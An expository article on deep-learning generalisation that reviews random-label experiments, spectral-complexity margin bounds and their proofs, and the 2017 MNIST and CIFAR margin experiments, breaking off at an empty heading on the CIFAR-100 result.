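# Does SGD select predictors whose complexity tracks the difficulty of the learning task? Evidence from random-label experiments

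## The question and the random-label experiment behind it

A neural network classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, passes it through a series of layers and returns one score for each possible class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The number, type and size of the layers make up the network's architecture.

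The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights and updates them in many small steps. Each step takes a training example, or a small random batch, computes a number called the loss that measures how badly the network does on it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, w_new = w − η∇ℓ(w, z), where w stands for the weights, z the example, ℓ the loss and η the step size, or learning rate. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, and training usually takes many.

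Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network interpolates the data when its training error is zero, and its generalisation gap then equals its test error.

### Many solutions, one training set

Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, in which case the examples do not determine the weights. Zhao (2026) illustrates this in *From Approximation to Emergence* with a model that has two weights and one training example, which it fits perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The weights (1/5, 2/5) and (0, 1/2) both satisfy this equation, but for the input (1, 0) the first pair predicts 0.2 and the second predicts 0. The training loss is zero for both, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

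The training method determines which solution is reached. Gradient descent that starts from zero and takes very small steps ends at (1/5, 2/5), the point on the line nearest the origin. If the same procedure adjusts the square roots of the weights and starts very close to zero, it ends near (0, 1/2), where the sum of the weights is smallest. The method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others, even though nothing explicitly requires it.

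With a million weights and fifty thousand images, there are far more solutions, and some perform very badly on new images. One can produce such a solution by training a model to fit the true labels on the training images and random labels on the test images. SGD on ordinary data evidently doesn't find these bad solutions. The question behind the experiments that follow is whether this is because SGD tends to find simple solutions, which become more complex only as far as fitting the labels requires.

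### Training on labels that mean nothing

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on labels that carried no information. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a class drawn at random, kept those labels fixed throughout training, and ran SGD with the same settings as on the true labels.

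The networks were two multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional designs that slide small filters across the image. They had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or roughly 24 to 35 per training image. The table shows their accuracy in per cent without weight decay or data augmentation; guessing would score 10. One version of Inception lacks batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training.

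| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

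Changing only the labels raised Inception's generalisation gap from about 14 percentage points to about 90. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels without retuning, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about chance level. With true labels and no regularisation, the same architecture reached 59.80% test accuracy.

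Zhang and colleagues reported that fitting random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) measured how many times convolutional networks had to process each CIFAR-10 image before they matched 95% of the training labels. They fitted a curve to this count as the training set grew, and it levels off at about 10 times per image for true labels and about 35 for random ones. With random labels, the networks also had to be wider as the number of images increased.

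Zhang and colleagues then tested the range between the two extremes. They gave each label the same probability of being replaced by a random class, and raised that probability from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level. As the noise increased, fitting took longer and test error climbed steadily towards 90%, the error rate of guessing. At intermediate levels, a network therefore both learns the remaining signal and memorises the noise. The series also provides a graded scale of task difficulty, meaning how hard the labels are to predict from the inputs.

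Difficulty in this sense is separate from how hard the labels are to fit, as experiments that altered the images show. Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each image in a different order, and in another run replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still reached zero training error, and they began to converge sooner than with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arbitrary labels are easier to fit to noise images because these lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

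Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting weights in each condition. With true labels, the networks' predictions largely agreed on the test images, which were not used in training. With random labels, their predictions agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on the test images, where each network's predictions became more confident as training continued. So the function SGD finds for a given set of random labels depends heavily on the starting weights.

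### Switching regularisation off and on

Regularisation, the family of techniques that discourage complicated fits, helps explain the good results on true labels, but networks still generalise without it. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, dropout disables random units, and data augmentation trains on cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the images. All three help. On CIFAR-10, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay and 85.75% with neither. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% when Zhang and colleagues turned off all three, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

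Explicit regularisation also does not reliably stop a network from memorising. With weight decay, Inception and the three-layer MLP still fitted all of the random CIFAR-10 labels, and the one-layer MLP fitted 99.21%, but AlexNet failed to converge. Inception also fitted more than 99% of the random labels with random cropping, or with flips and rotations, after longer training and a change to one setting. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test error.

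### Why counting what a network can fit does not help

Classical learning theory explains a small generalisation gap by the poverty of the model class, the set of all functions that the learner might return. If the class can produce only a few patterns of labels, a good fit to many examples is unlikely to be luck. One measure of richness, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, comes very close to the random-label experiment itself. For two classes written as +1 and −1, it is

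R = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are random signs, h runs over the functions in the class, and E is the average over draws of the signs. It measures how well the best function in the class can match pure noise. A class that matches every draw scores 1, the maximum, and a bound on test error built from that value allows any error at all.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just below it. The lowest input then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so one can solve for the output weights one after another. For CIFAR-10 as Zhang and colleagues prepared it, with 50,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this network has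 102,352 weights. That is less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table, though this network is much wider.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical analysis of the debate, explain why the set of predictors SGD can reach is not simple in the classical sense, even if it is only a small part of what the architecture can express. If the set were simple in that sense, training error and test error would stay close together on any data. Random labels force test error up to chance, so training error would have been high too, but SGD brought it close to zero.

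Uniform stability fails for a related reason. It measures how much the loss can change, in the worst case, when one training example is swapped for another. The worst case is taken over all possible datasets, so its value is the same whatever the labels are. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the Alignment Forum, makes the same distinction. The result rules out measures that depend only on the model class and on data-independent properties of the learning algorithm. It leaves open measures computed from the trained network, with or without its training examples.

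The experiment became a minimum test for proposed measures of generalisation. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), the updated version of the original paper, argues that a measure that comes out the same on true and random labels cannot be a good measure of generalisation. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a measure explains generalisation. For example, the number of epochs needed to fit the data is also higher for random labels, but few people would offer that as an explanation of why networks generalise.

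### The claim about SGD

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proposed measuring a network's spectral complexity, a number computed from the sizes of its weight matrices. They trained an AlexNet-style network with plain SGD on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with true and with random labels. The spectral complexity of the trained networks rose and fell with the generalisation gap. They took this to suggest that SGD picks predictors whose complexity "scales with the difficulty of the learning task", and that their bound on test error responds to that complexity.

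The statement about SGD makes two claims that need different evidence. One is the descriptive claim that networks trained on harder tasks have higher measured complexity. Researchers can check it by training networks on tasks of varying difficulty and computing the measure for each.

On the other, causal reading, SGD is the reason that complexity tracks difficulty. Comparing true with random labels cannot settle this, because SGD did the training in both cases. Any function that fits random labels may have to be complicated, whatever method found it. Or most of the weight settings that fit true labels in this kind of architecture may be simple, so that picking one at random would do about as well as SGD. SGD selects simple predictors only if complicated ones also fit the true labels and SGD avoids them. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged that there was still no analysis showing that SGD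 on standard networks returns predictors with large margins, meaning that the score for the correct class is well above the others.

### Three things called complexity

Classical theorems concern the complexity of a class of functions, whereas the claim about SGD concerns individual trained networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this shift is easy to miss and creates a problem, because they know of no theorem that links a single model's simplicity to good generalisation as classical theory does for classes. Bounds like that of Bartlett and colleagues use the trained network's norms to define a class, then prove a result about the whole class. For interpolating networks, the resulting bounds are typically too large to guarantee anything. "Complexity" also has at least three meanings when applied to individual networks.

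Complexity can mean the size of the weights, such as the square root of the sum of their squares. This is easy to compute, but the same function can have weights of different sizes. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes the total size but leaves every output the same. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in a linear model of MNIST digits. Preprocessing the images with wavelet filters raised the norm of the smallest solution that fits the training data exactly from about 220 to 390, yet test error halved, from 1.2% to 0.6%. Complexity can also mean the rank of a weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks' inner layers had low rank after training on true labels and much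 higher rank after training on random labels.

Complexity can also mean how sharply a function's outputs change when its input changes slightly. The Lipschitz constant bounds this rate of change. Two networks that compute the same function have the same Lipschitz constant, even if their weights differ. The machine-learning theorist Mikhail Belkin uses this sense of complexity when he suggests choosing the smoothest function that fits the data, a proposal that Sterkenburg and colleagues examine.

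The remaining sense of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces the function. Some recent accounts claim that neural networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions. But the length depends on the language of the description, and a language that makes one function's description short can make another's long. Counting parameters instead doesn't solve this problem. The family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, but its VC dimension is infinite.

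Spectral complexity draws on the first two senses but does not measure description length. It is computed from the weights, and its main factor is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it can be large even when the function changes slowly.

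## How a normalised margin is computed

The margin of a labelled example is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For a network F, an input x and its correct class y,

margin = F(x)_y − max over j ≠ y of F(x)_j.

If the margin is positive, the network classifies the example correctly. If it is large, the scores would have to change a lot before the prediction changed. The definition uses only the output scores, although one can also measure margins at the hidden layers.

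### Raw margins depend on the scale of the weights

Multiplying every weight in a network's last layer by ten makes every score, and therefore every margin, ten times as large, but the class with the highest score stays the same for every input. A margin of 5 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the network that produced it.

Training keeps changing the scale of the network's scores. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. With two classes and a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). This is 0.313 at a margin of 1 and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10, and it never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its last layer lowers the loss on all of them, so no finite set of weights minimises the loss.

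Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some weight vector separates the classes, gradient descent with a small enough step size makes a linear classifier's weights grow without limit. At every finite point, a small move in the direction of the separating vector lowers the loss, so the slope is never zero. Gradient descent drives the slope towards zero, which is possible only if the weights keep growing. The length of the weight vector rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it. Fitting numbers with a squared loss is different, because exact solutions such as those of w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 lie at a finite distance from the origin. In classification, as Zhao stresses, one has to treat the scale of the weights separately from their direction, because only the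 direction converges.

Two networks can have different raw margins just because one trained for longer. Comparing the margins requires dividing each by some measure of its network's scale.

### How earlier methods removed the scale

For a linear classifier that predicts from the sign of w·x, the natural divisor is the length of w. Dividing the margin by this length gives the distance from the input to the decision boundary, which doesn't change when w is rescaled. Bartlett and colleagues trace the idea of seeking large margins to a 1982 book by Vladimir Vapnik. Support vector machines, which he and others developed in the 1990s, choose the boundary farthest from its nearest training example.

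Peter Bartlett extended the theory to neural networks two decades before the paper on spectral complexity. In *For valid generalization ...* (1996), he argued that the size of a network's weights matters more than their number. He considered networks of sigmoid units, which squash their output into a fixed range, and limited the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit to at most A. His bound on test error does not depend on the number of units, which was attractive because networks often worked well with fewer training examples than weights. But it depends heavily on depth. With ℓ layers, the bound contains A to the power ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2, or A¹⁵ for five layers.

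Boosting presented a puzzle much like the one that deep networks present now. A boosting algorithm trains many simple classifiers in succession, concentrating each on the examples that earlier ones tended to misclassify, and combines them by a weighted vote. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues boosted decision trees on a dataset of letters. With five trees, training error was already zero and test error was 8.4%. With a thousand trees, test error had fallen to 3.1%, although the combined classifier was far larger.

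Schapire and colleagues based their explanation on margins with the scale removed. They made the voting weights sum to one and defined an example's margin as the total weight of the votes for the correct label minus the largest total weight for any wrong label, so margins lie between −1 and 1. After five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after a hundred trees none did. They proved that test error is at most the share of training examples with margins up to a threshold θ, plus a term that shrinks as θ or the number of examples grows and does not depend on the number of trees. They acknowledged that the bound was too loose for practical predictions and used it to explain the shape of the curves.

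### Spectral complexity, term by term

A deep network's scale is spread over several weight matrices, not contained in a single vector of votes that can be normalised to sum to one. Moving scale from one layer to the next does not change the network's output, so the margin's divisor should not depend on how the scale is distributed across layers. A product of one norm per layer has this property.

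Take a network with L layers, weight matrices A₁ to A_L and a fixed nonlinearity after each. Its spectral complexity is

R = ( ∏ᵢ ρᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_σ ) × ( Σᵢ ( ‖Aᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

The first bracket is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The spectral norm ‖Aᵢ‖_σ is the largest factor by which the matrix Aᵢ can stretch a vector, and ρᵢ is the corresponding limit for the nonlinearity. ρᵢ is 1 for the ReLU and for max-pooling with non-overlapping regions. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each region of an image, and if each value can fall into as many as m regions, ρᵢ rises to √m.

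The second bracket is the correction factor. For each layer, it takes the difference between the weight matrix and a reference matrix Mᵢ chosen before seeing the data. Bartlett and colleagues used zero for AlexNet. They suggested the identity matrix for residual networks, in which each layer adds a change to its input, so that the measure reflects how far a layer is from leaving its input unchanged. The norm ‖·‖₂,₁ treats each unit's incoming weights as a vector and sums the lengths of these vectors. Dividing by the spectral norm removes the layer's scale. The unusual exponents come from the proof.

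With zero reference matrices, the ratio for each layer lies between 1 and W, where W is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the inputs as a layer. The ratio is 1 if only one unit has any incoming weights, and it approaches W if many units have weights of similar size that point in different directions. The correction factor therefore lies between L^(3/2) and W × L^(3/2). For eight layers, the lower bound is about 22.6.

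Bartlett and colleagues counted it as a merit of their bound that the numbers of layers and units appear in it only inside logarithms. But in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017), Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir pointed out that the bound still depends strongly on depth through its sum over layers. Even if the product of spectral norms stayed constant as layers were added, the bound would become vacuous once the number of layers reached roughly the cube root of the number of examples.

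An earlier version of the formula used the sum of all absolute weights instead of the sum of lengths. The newer norm is never larger, and for units with d inputs it can be up to √d times smaller. Bartlett and colleagues drew all their figures with the older norm, but they also tried the newer one and found a negligible difference.

### The bound and the margin that comes from it

Theorem 1.1 of Bartlett and colleagues concerns n training examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw, every network of the given form and every threshold γ > 0 satisfy

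test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin ≤ γ) + Õ( ‖X‖₂ R ln(W) / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ).

Here ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the training inputs, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Raising γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training examples as failures. The inequality holds for all thresholds γ at once, so one can choose the best γ after training.

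The complexity term depends on γ only through its ratio to R‖X‖₂/n. That quantity is the divisor:

normalised margin = margin / ( R ‖X‖₂ / n ).

Every training example has a normalised margin, so a trained network has a distribution of them. Two networks can be compared by the share of examples whose margins fall below a chosen threshold. The network with the smaller share has the smaller bound at that threshold, apart from logarithmic terms. If its distribution lies further to the right throughout, its bound is smaller at every threshold.

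If the inputs have typical length B, then ‖X‖₂ is about B√n and the divisor is about RB/√n. The bound therefore tightens with more examples, provided R does not also grow.

The theorem gives a useful guarantee for networks like these only if the normalised margins are enormous. Bartlett and colleagues proved a version of the bound for norm limits set in advance, and its complexity term is 72 · ln(n) · ln(2W) divided by the normalised threshold. A full-size CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so W is at least 3,072. With 50,000 images, the numerator is at least about 6,800, and the threshold would have to exceed this for the bound to fall below 100% error. Bartlett and colleagues instead used the theorem to decide what to divide the margins by, and then compared the distributions of the normalised margins.

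Nothing in the theorem refers to SGD. A network with large normalised margins has the same bound whatever method found its weights.

### A two-layer example

The example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two output scores, with no nonlinearity after the second layer. Its weight matrices are A₁ = diag(2, 1) and A₂ = diag(3, 1), where diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The reference matrices are zero.

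The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which is 2 for the first layer and 3 for the second, so the product is 6. The units' incoming weight vectors have lengths 2 and 1 in the first layer, which add up to 3, and lengths 3 and 1 in the second, which add up to 4. Dividing each sum by its layer's spectral norm gives 3/2 and 4/3. Raising these ratios to the power 2/3 gives about 1.310 and 1.211, which add up to 2.522. Raising that sum to the power 3/2 gives a correction factor of about 4.00, so the spectral complexity is about 24.0.

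The two training examples are the input (1, 1) in class 1 and (0, 1) in class 2. The hidden units turn (1, 1) into (2, 1), and the output layer turns this into the scores (6, 1), which give a margin of 5. The input (0, 1) produces the scores (0, 1), which give a margin of 1. The squared entries of the two inputs add up to 3, so ‖X‖₂ is √3, and the divisor is 24.0 × √3 / 2, or about 20.8. The normalised margins are about 0.24 and 0.05.

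The table gives the results for this network and three altered versions. In the last version, a third hidden unit receives ten times the second input, but its outgoing weights are zero, so it does not affect the scores.

| Network | Product of spectral norms | Correction factor | Spectral complexity | Margins | Normalised margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4.00 | 24.0 | 5 and 1 | 0.24 and 0.05 |
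| A₂ doubled | 12 | 4.00 | 48.1 | 10 and 2 | 0.24 and 0.05 |
| A₁ doubled, A₂ halved | 6 | 4.00 | 24.0 | 5 and 1 | 0.24 and 0.05 |
| Idle hidden unit added | 30.1 | 3.71 | 112.0 | 5 and 1 | 0.05 and 0.01 |

Doubling A₂ doubles both the margins and the spectral complexity, so the normalised margins stay the same. If the reference matrices were not zero, this would hold only approximately, because doubling a matrix does not double its difference from a fixed nonzero matrix.

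With the idle unit, the network computes the same function as before, but its normalised margins fall by a factor of almost five. A high spectral complexity can therefore come from weights that do not affect the predictions. The product can also overstate the Lipschitz constant when no unit is idle. If the 3 and the 1 in A₂ change places, the network never stretches the difference between two inputs by more than a factor of 3, but the product is still 6.

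Dividing by the product relates the margin to the input's distance from the decision boundary. If two inputs are a distance r apart, the network's scores for them differ by at most 6r in this example, and its margins by at most 12r. The input (1, 1), with a margin of 5, must therefore move at least 5/12, or about 0.42, before the network misclassifies it. The true distance to the boundary is about 0.82.

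### How the proof works

The proof measures how many essentially different sets of outputs the networks in a class can produce on the training inputs. A cover at scale ε is a finite list of output sets such that the outputs of every network in the class are within ε of some entry. A class with a short list at a coarse scale has little capacity to fit noise.

The argument begins with a single layer, which multiplies its inputs X by a matrix A. One can write the product XA as a weighted average of very simple matrices, each of which carries a single input feature to a single unit, with a plus or a minus sign. A lemma that Bartlett and colleagues credit to Maurey then allows a shortcut. Drawing k of the simple matrices at random, in proportion to their weights, and averaging them gives an approximation whose squared error shrinks as 1/k. So some average of k simple matrices must be close to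 XA, and the list of all such averages is a cover. The logarithm of its length is about

( ‖A‖₂,₁² ‖X‖₂² / ε² ) × ln(2dm),

where d and m are the numbers of inputs and units in the layer. Each column of A here holds one unit's incoming weights, so A is the transpose of the weight matrix in the formula for R. The size of the layer enters only through the logarithm. With the more familiar Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, an extra factor for the dimension would appear.

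The next step is to pass the cover through the layers. Replacing one layer's output with the nearest entry in its list introduces a small error, which every later layer can magnify by up to its spectral norm. Earlier layers can magnify the data that reach the layer, which lengthens its list. Each layer's contribution therefore contains the spectral norms of all the other layers. Multiplying and dividing this contribution by the layer's own spectral norm gives the product of all the spectral norms, times the ratio that appears in the correction factor.

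The lengths of the lists multiply, so their logarithms add. This sum depends on how the total permitted error is divided among the layers, and it is smallest when each layer's share is proportional to its ratio raised to the power 2/3. The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from this choice. The logarithm of the length of the whole network's list is then about R²‖X‖₂²/ε², up to a factor logarithmic in W.

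The last step turns the cover into an error bound. Bartlett and colleagues replaced the count of errors with a ramp, a loss that is 1 for a misclassified example, 0 for a margin above γ, and falls in a straight line between the two. The threshold γ enters the formula because the ramp has a slope of 1/γ, so small changes in the outputs affect the loss less when γ is large. A standard inequality due to Dudley converts the lengths of the lists at different scales into a limit on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random signs. That limit in turn bounds the gap between the average ramp loss on the training set and on new data.

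The argument so far assumes norm limits set in advance, but a network's norms are known only after training. Bartlett and colleagues therefore repeated the argument for a grid of possible limits and divided the failure probability δ among them. The result holds for every network, but with a larger constant and a few more logarithms.

### Which part of the formula is unavoidable

Bartlett and colleagues also proved a bound in the opposite direction, Theorem 3.4. Consider all ReLU networks with one output and at least two units in every other layer whose spectral norms have a product of at most r. The Rademacher complexity of this class is at least c‖X‖₂r/n for some constant c. (The published statement omits the 1/n, which the paper's own definition of Rademacher complexity requires.)

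The proof builds linear functions out of ReLU networks. The first layer computes a·x and −a·x, the ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero, the middle layers pass both values through unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first to recover a·x. The product of the network's spectral norms is twice the length of a. The class therefore contains every linear function whose weight vector has length at most r/2, so it can match random signs at least as well as those functions can.

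This lower bound matches the product of spectral norms in R but has no term corresponding to the correction factor, which can range from L^(3/2) to W·L^(3/2). It therefore leaves open whether the factor is only a by-product of the proof. Golowich and colleagues later showed that some correction of this kind is necessary, by proving that if only the spectral norms are bounded, the Rademacher complexity can also grow with the square root of the width. Their construction needs networks with several outputs.

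Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, obtained a similar result for a single output. If the spectral norms have fixed limits and the inputs have enough dimensions, the number of points that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can label in every possible way at a given margin grows in proportion to the width. They illustrate the cause with an n-by-n matrix whose entries are +1/√n or −1/√n at random. Its expected spectral norm stays below a fixed constant however large n is, but taking the absolute value of every entry raises the norm to √n. A nonlinearity with a kink at zero can therefore produce large values even when the spectral norm of the original matrix is small.

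Vardi and colleagues also proved that a limit on the Frobenius norm is sufficient for networks with one hidden layer. This norm can be far smaller than the sum of lengths in the formula for R, and *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the gap between the two norms has no upper limit as matrices grow. In some cases, including some convolutional networks with one hidden layer, Vardi and colleagues found that a limit on the spectral norm alone is enough. The AlexNet in the 2017 experiments is also convolutional, though much deeper, so the correction factor may well be larger than its architecture requires. In the normalised margin, the product of spectral norms therefore has a firmer theoretical basis than the correction factor, whose exact form is partly a matter of choice.

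### The same product from a PAC-Bayes argument

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar formula with a different, shorter proof. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a randomised predictor, here a trained network with Gaussian noise added to every weight. The bound grows with the distance between the distribution of the noisy weights and a reference distribution that does not depend on the training data. If the reference is centred on zero, this distance is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the variance of the noise, so more noise gives a tighter bound.

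The margin limits how much noise one can add. To return from the noisy network to the original one, the argument requires that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no output score by as much as γ/4. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that if the noise in each layer is small relative to its weights, the change in the output is at most

e · B · ( ∏ᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_σ ) · Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖_σ / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ,

where Uᵢ is the noise in layer i, B is the largest length of an input and e is about 2.718. A network with large margins and a small product of spectral norms can therefore tolerate more noise. Substituting the largest permissible noise into the PAC-Bayes bound again gives a term proportional to the product of spectral norms divided by γ.

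The PAC-Bayes version differs only in its correction factor. It replaces the sum with the exponents 2/3 and 3/2 with L√W times the square root of Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_F² / ‖Aᵢ‖_σ², where ‖Aᵢ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. For the two-layer example this gives about 4.35, against 4.00 for the formula of Bartlett and colleagues. The PAC-Bayes version was better for dense weights when Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of absolute weights. After they changed to the sum of lengths, both groups agreed that their bound, Theorem 1.1, is at least as tight as the PAC-Bayes one, apart from logarithms.

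Two unrelated proofs lead to the same product, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of either technique. However, both proofs assume that every layer stretches its input as much as it can, which may not happen with real data. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, attribute some of the looseness of the PAC-Bayes version to adding the same amount of noise to every weight and largely ignoring the architecture. They let the noise vary with the sensitivity of the output to each weight, and obtained tighter bounds for fully connected, residual and convolutional networks.

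## What the 2017 experiment on MNIST and CIFAR found

Bartlett and colleagues used the same network and training settings, including the step size, for every dataset, so differences in the results should come from the data and not from tuning. The network was essentially AlexNet without its normalisation layers. They trained it with plain SGD at a step size of 0.01 and used no weight decay or other regularisation.

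The plots from the 2017 experiment show the distribution of normalised margins for each trained network as a smooth curve. A curve further to the right corresponds to a smaller bound on test error.

### True and random labels on CIFAR-10

The main comparison is between two networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, one with the true labels and one with random labels. Their raw margins had similar distributions, so nobody could tell from these which network had memorised noise. After normalisation, the random-label network's margins were generally smaller than those of the true-label network.

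Both networks trained on the same images, so the size of the data was the same, and their raw margins were also about the same. This difference must therefore come from the spectral complexity of the weight matrices, which was higher when SGD trained on random labels.

The separation does not seem to depend on the exact form of the correction factor. The plots use the older version, a sum of absolute weights, but Bartlett and colleagues got much the same results with the Frobenius norm and with the final version.

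The 2017 experiment also tested whether the margin of a single image indicates how robust its predicted label is to noise. Adding random noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins changed the predicted label in 5.86% of cases, while the same amount of noise changed 0.04% of the labels on high-margin images. This supports the idea that a margin measures robustness, but it isn't evidence for the normalisation, which divides every margin in a given network by the same number.

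### Growth during training

Bartlett and colleagues also tracked the product of the spectral norms, which they call the Lipschitz constant, across epochs. It correlated tightly with the generalisation gap, whereas the overall length of the weight vector did not. Because the Lipschitz constant and the gap have different units, they rescaled the Lipschitz constants for the plot until the two random-label curves met. The agreement between those curves is therefore partly a result of the rescaling. Better evidence comes from comparing the true-label curves under the same rescaling, but this amounts to two training runs.

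The correspondence also broke down late in training, when the generalisation gap levelled off but the Lipschitz constant kept growing. Cross-entropy loss tends to keep the weights growing, but this may not fully explain the result, because Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found similar growth with a squared loss. With cross-entropy, the product of spectral norms grew by a factor of 66 during training in a fully connected network with 256 units per layer, and by a factor of 10 in one with 65,536.

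In Bartlett and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the weights kept growing over the epochs, but dividing by the margins removed the effect of this growth, and the normalised margin distributions settled down. Without this normalisation, all the other comparisons would depend on when each training run stopped.

Bartlett and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with several strengths of weight decay and saw no visible difference in the normalised margins. Weight decay shrinks the weights, but a network with smaller weights also has smaller raw margins, so its normalised margins need not be larger. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether some other form of regularisation could enlarge the normalised margins, as special methods had done in boosting.

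The product of spectral norms is only an upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, so calling it the "Lipschitz constant" is inaccurate. Khromov and Singh compared it with a lower bound, the steepest slope of the network at any of its training inputs. In a toy problem with two input dimensions, the lower bound was 136 and the product was 389. A dense search of the whole input region found a steepest slope of 144. For ResNet50, a much deeper network trained on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

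The choice between them affects the claim about difficulty. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10, with anywhere from none to all of the labels shuffled. As the share of shuffled labels rose, the steepest slope first increased and then fell. They suggest that it starts to fall when there is more noise than the network can memorise, and the network then collapses towards a smoother function. In wider networks, the fall began at a higher share of shuffled labels. Complexity should therefore rise steadily with label noise only in networks large enough to fit the noise. The AlexNet in the 2017 experiment was presumably large enough, since Bartlett and colleagues marked the epoch at which its training error reached zero.

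### Comparing one dataset with another

The remaining comparisons varied the dataset. The table lists the datasets from largest to smallest normalised margin and shows whether a network could do better than guessing on new images.

| Training data | Position of the normalised margins | Are the labels predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, true labels | Far to the right of CIFAR-10 | Yes, almost perfectly |
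| CIFAR-10, true labels | To the right of CIFAR-10 with random labels | Yes |
| CIFAR-100, true labels | About level with CIFAR-10 with random labels | Yes, in part |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | Reference | No |
| MNIST, random labels | Slightly to the left of the reference | No |
| Gaussian noise in place of the CIFAR-10 images | To the left of the reference | No |

MNIST's margins all lay far to the right of CIFAR-10's, which agrees with common experience, since many methods reach about 1% test error on MNIST. Random labels moved MNIST from the easiest position to one of the hardest, slightly harder than CIFAR-10 with random labels. So the measure depends on the relation between images and labels, not just on digits being simpler pictures than photographs.

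The lower half of the table is harder to square with the idea that normalised margins measure difficulty. In the last three rows the labels carry no information about the images, so a network can only guess on new data, and its expected test error is about 90% in each case. Yet the normalised margins differ. Bartlett and colleagues drew the noise images from a Gaussian distribution with the same means and correlations as the real photographs, and concluded that random inputs are harder than random labels. "Harder" here means only that the network that fitted the random inputs had smaller normalised margins. Test labels are equally unpredictable in both cases, and random inputs were no slower to learn in a similar experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

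### The CIFAR-100 result

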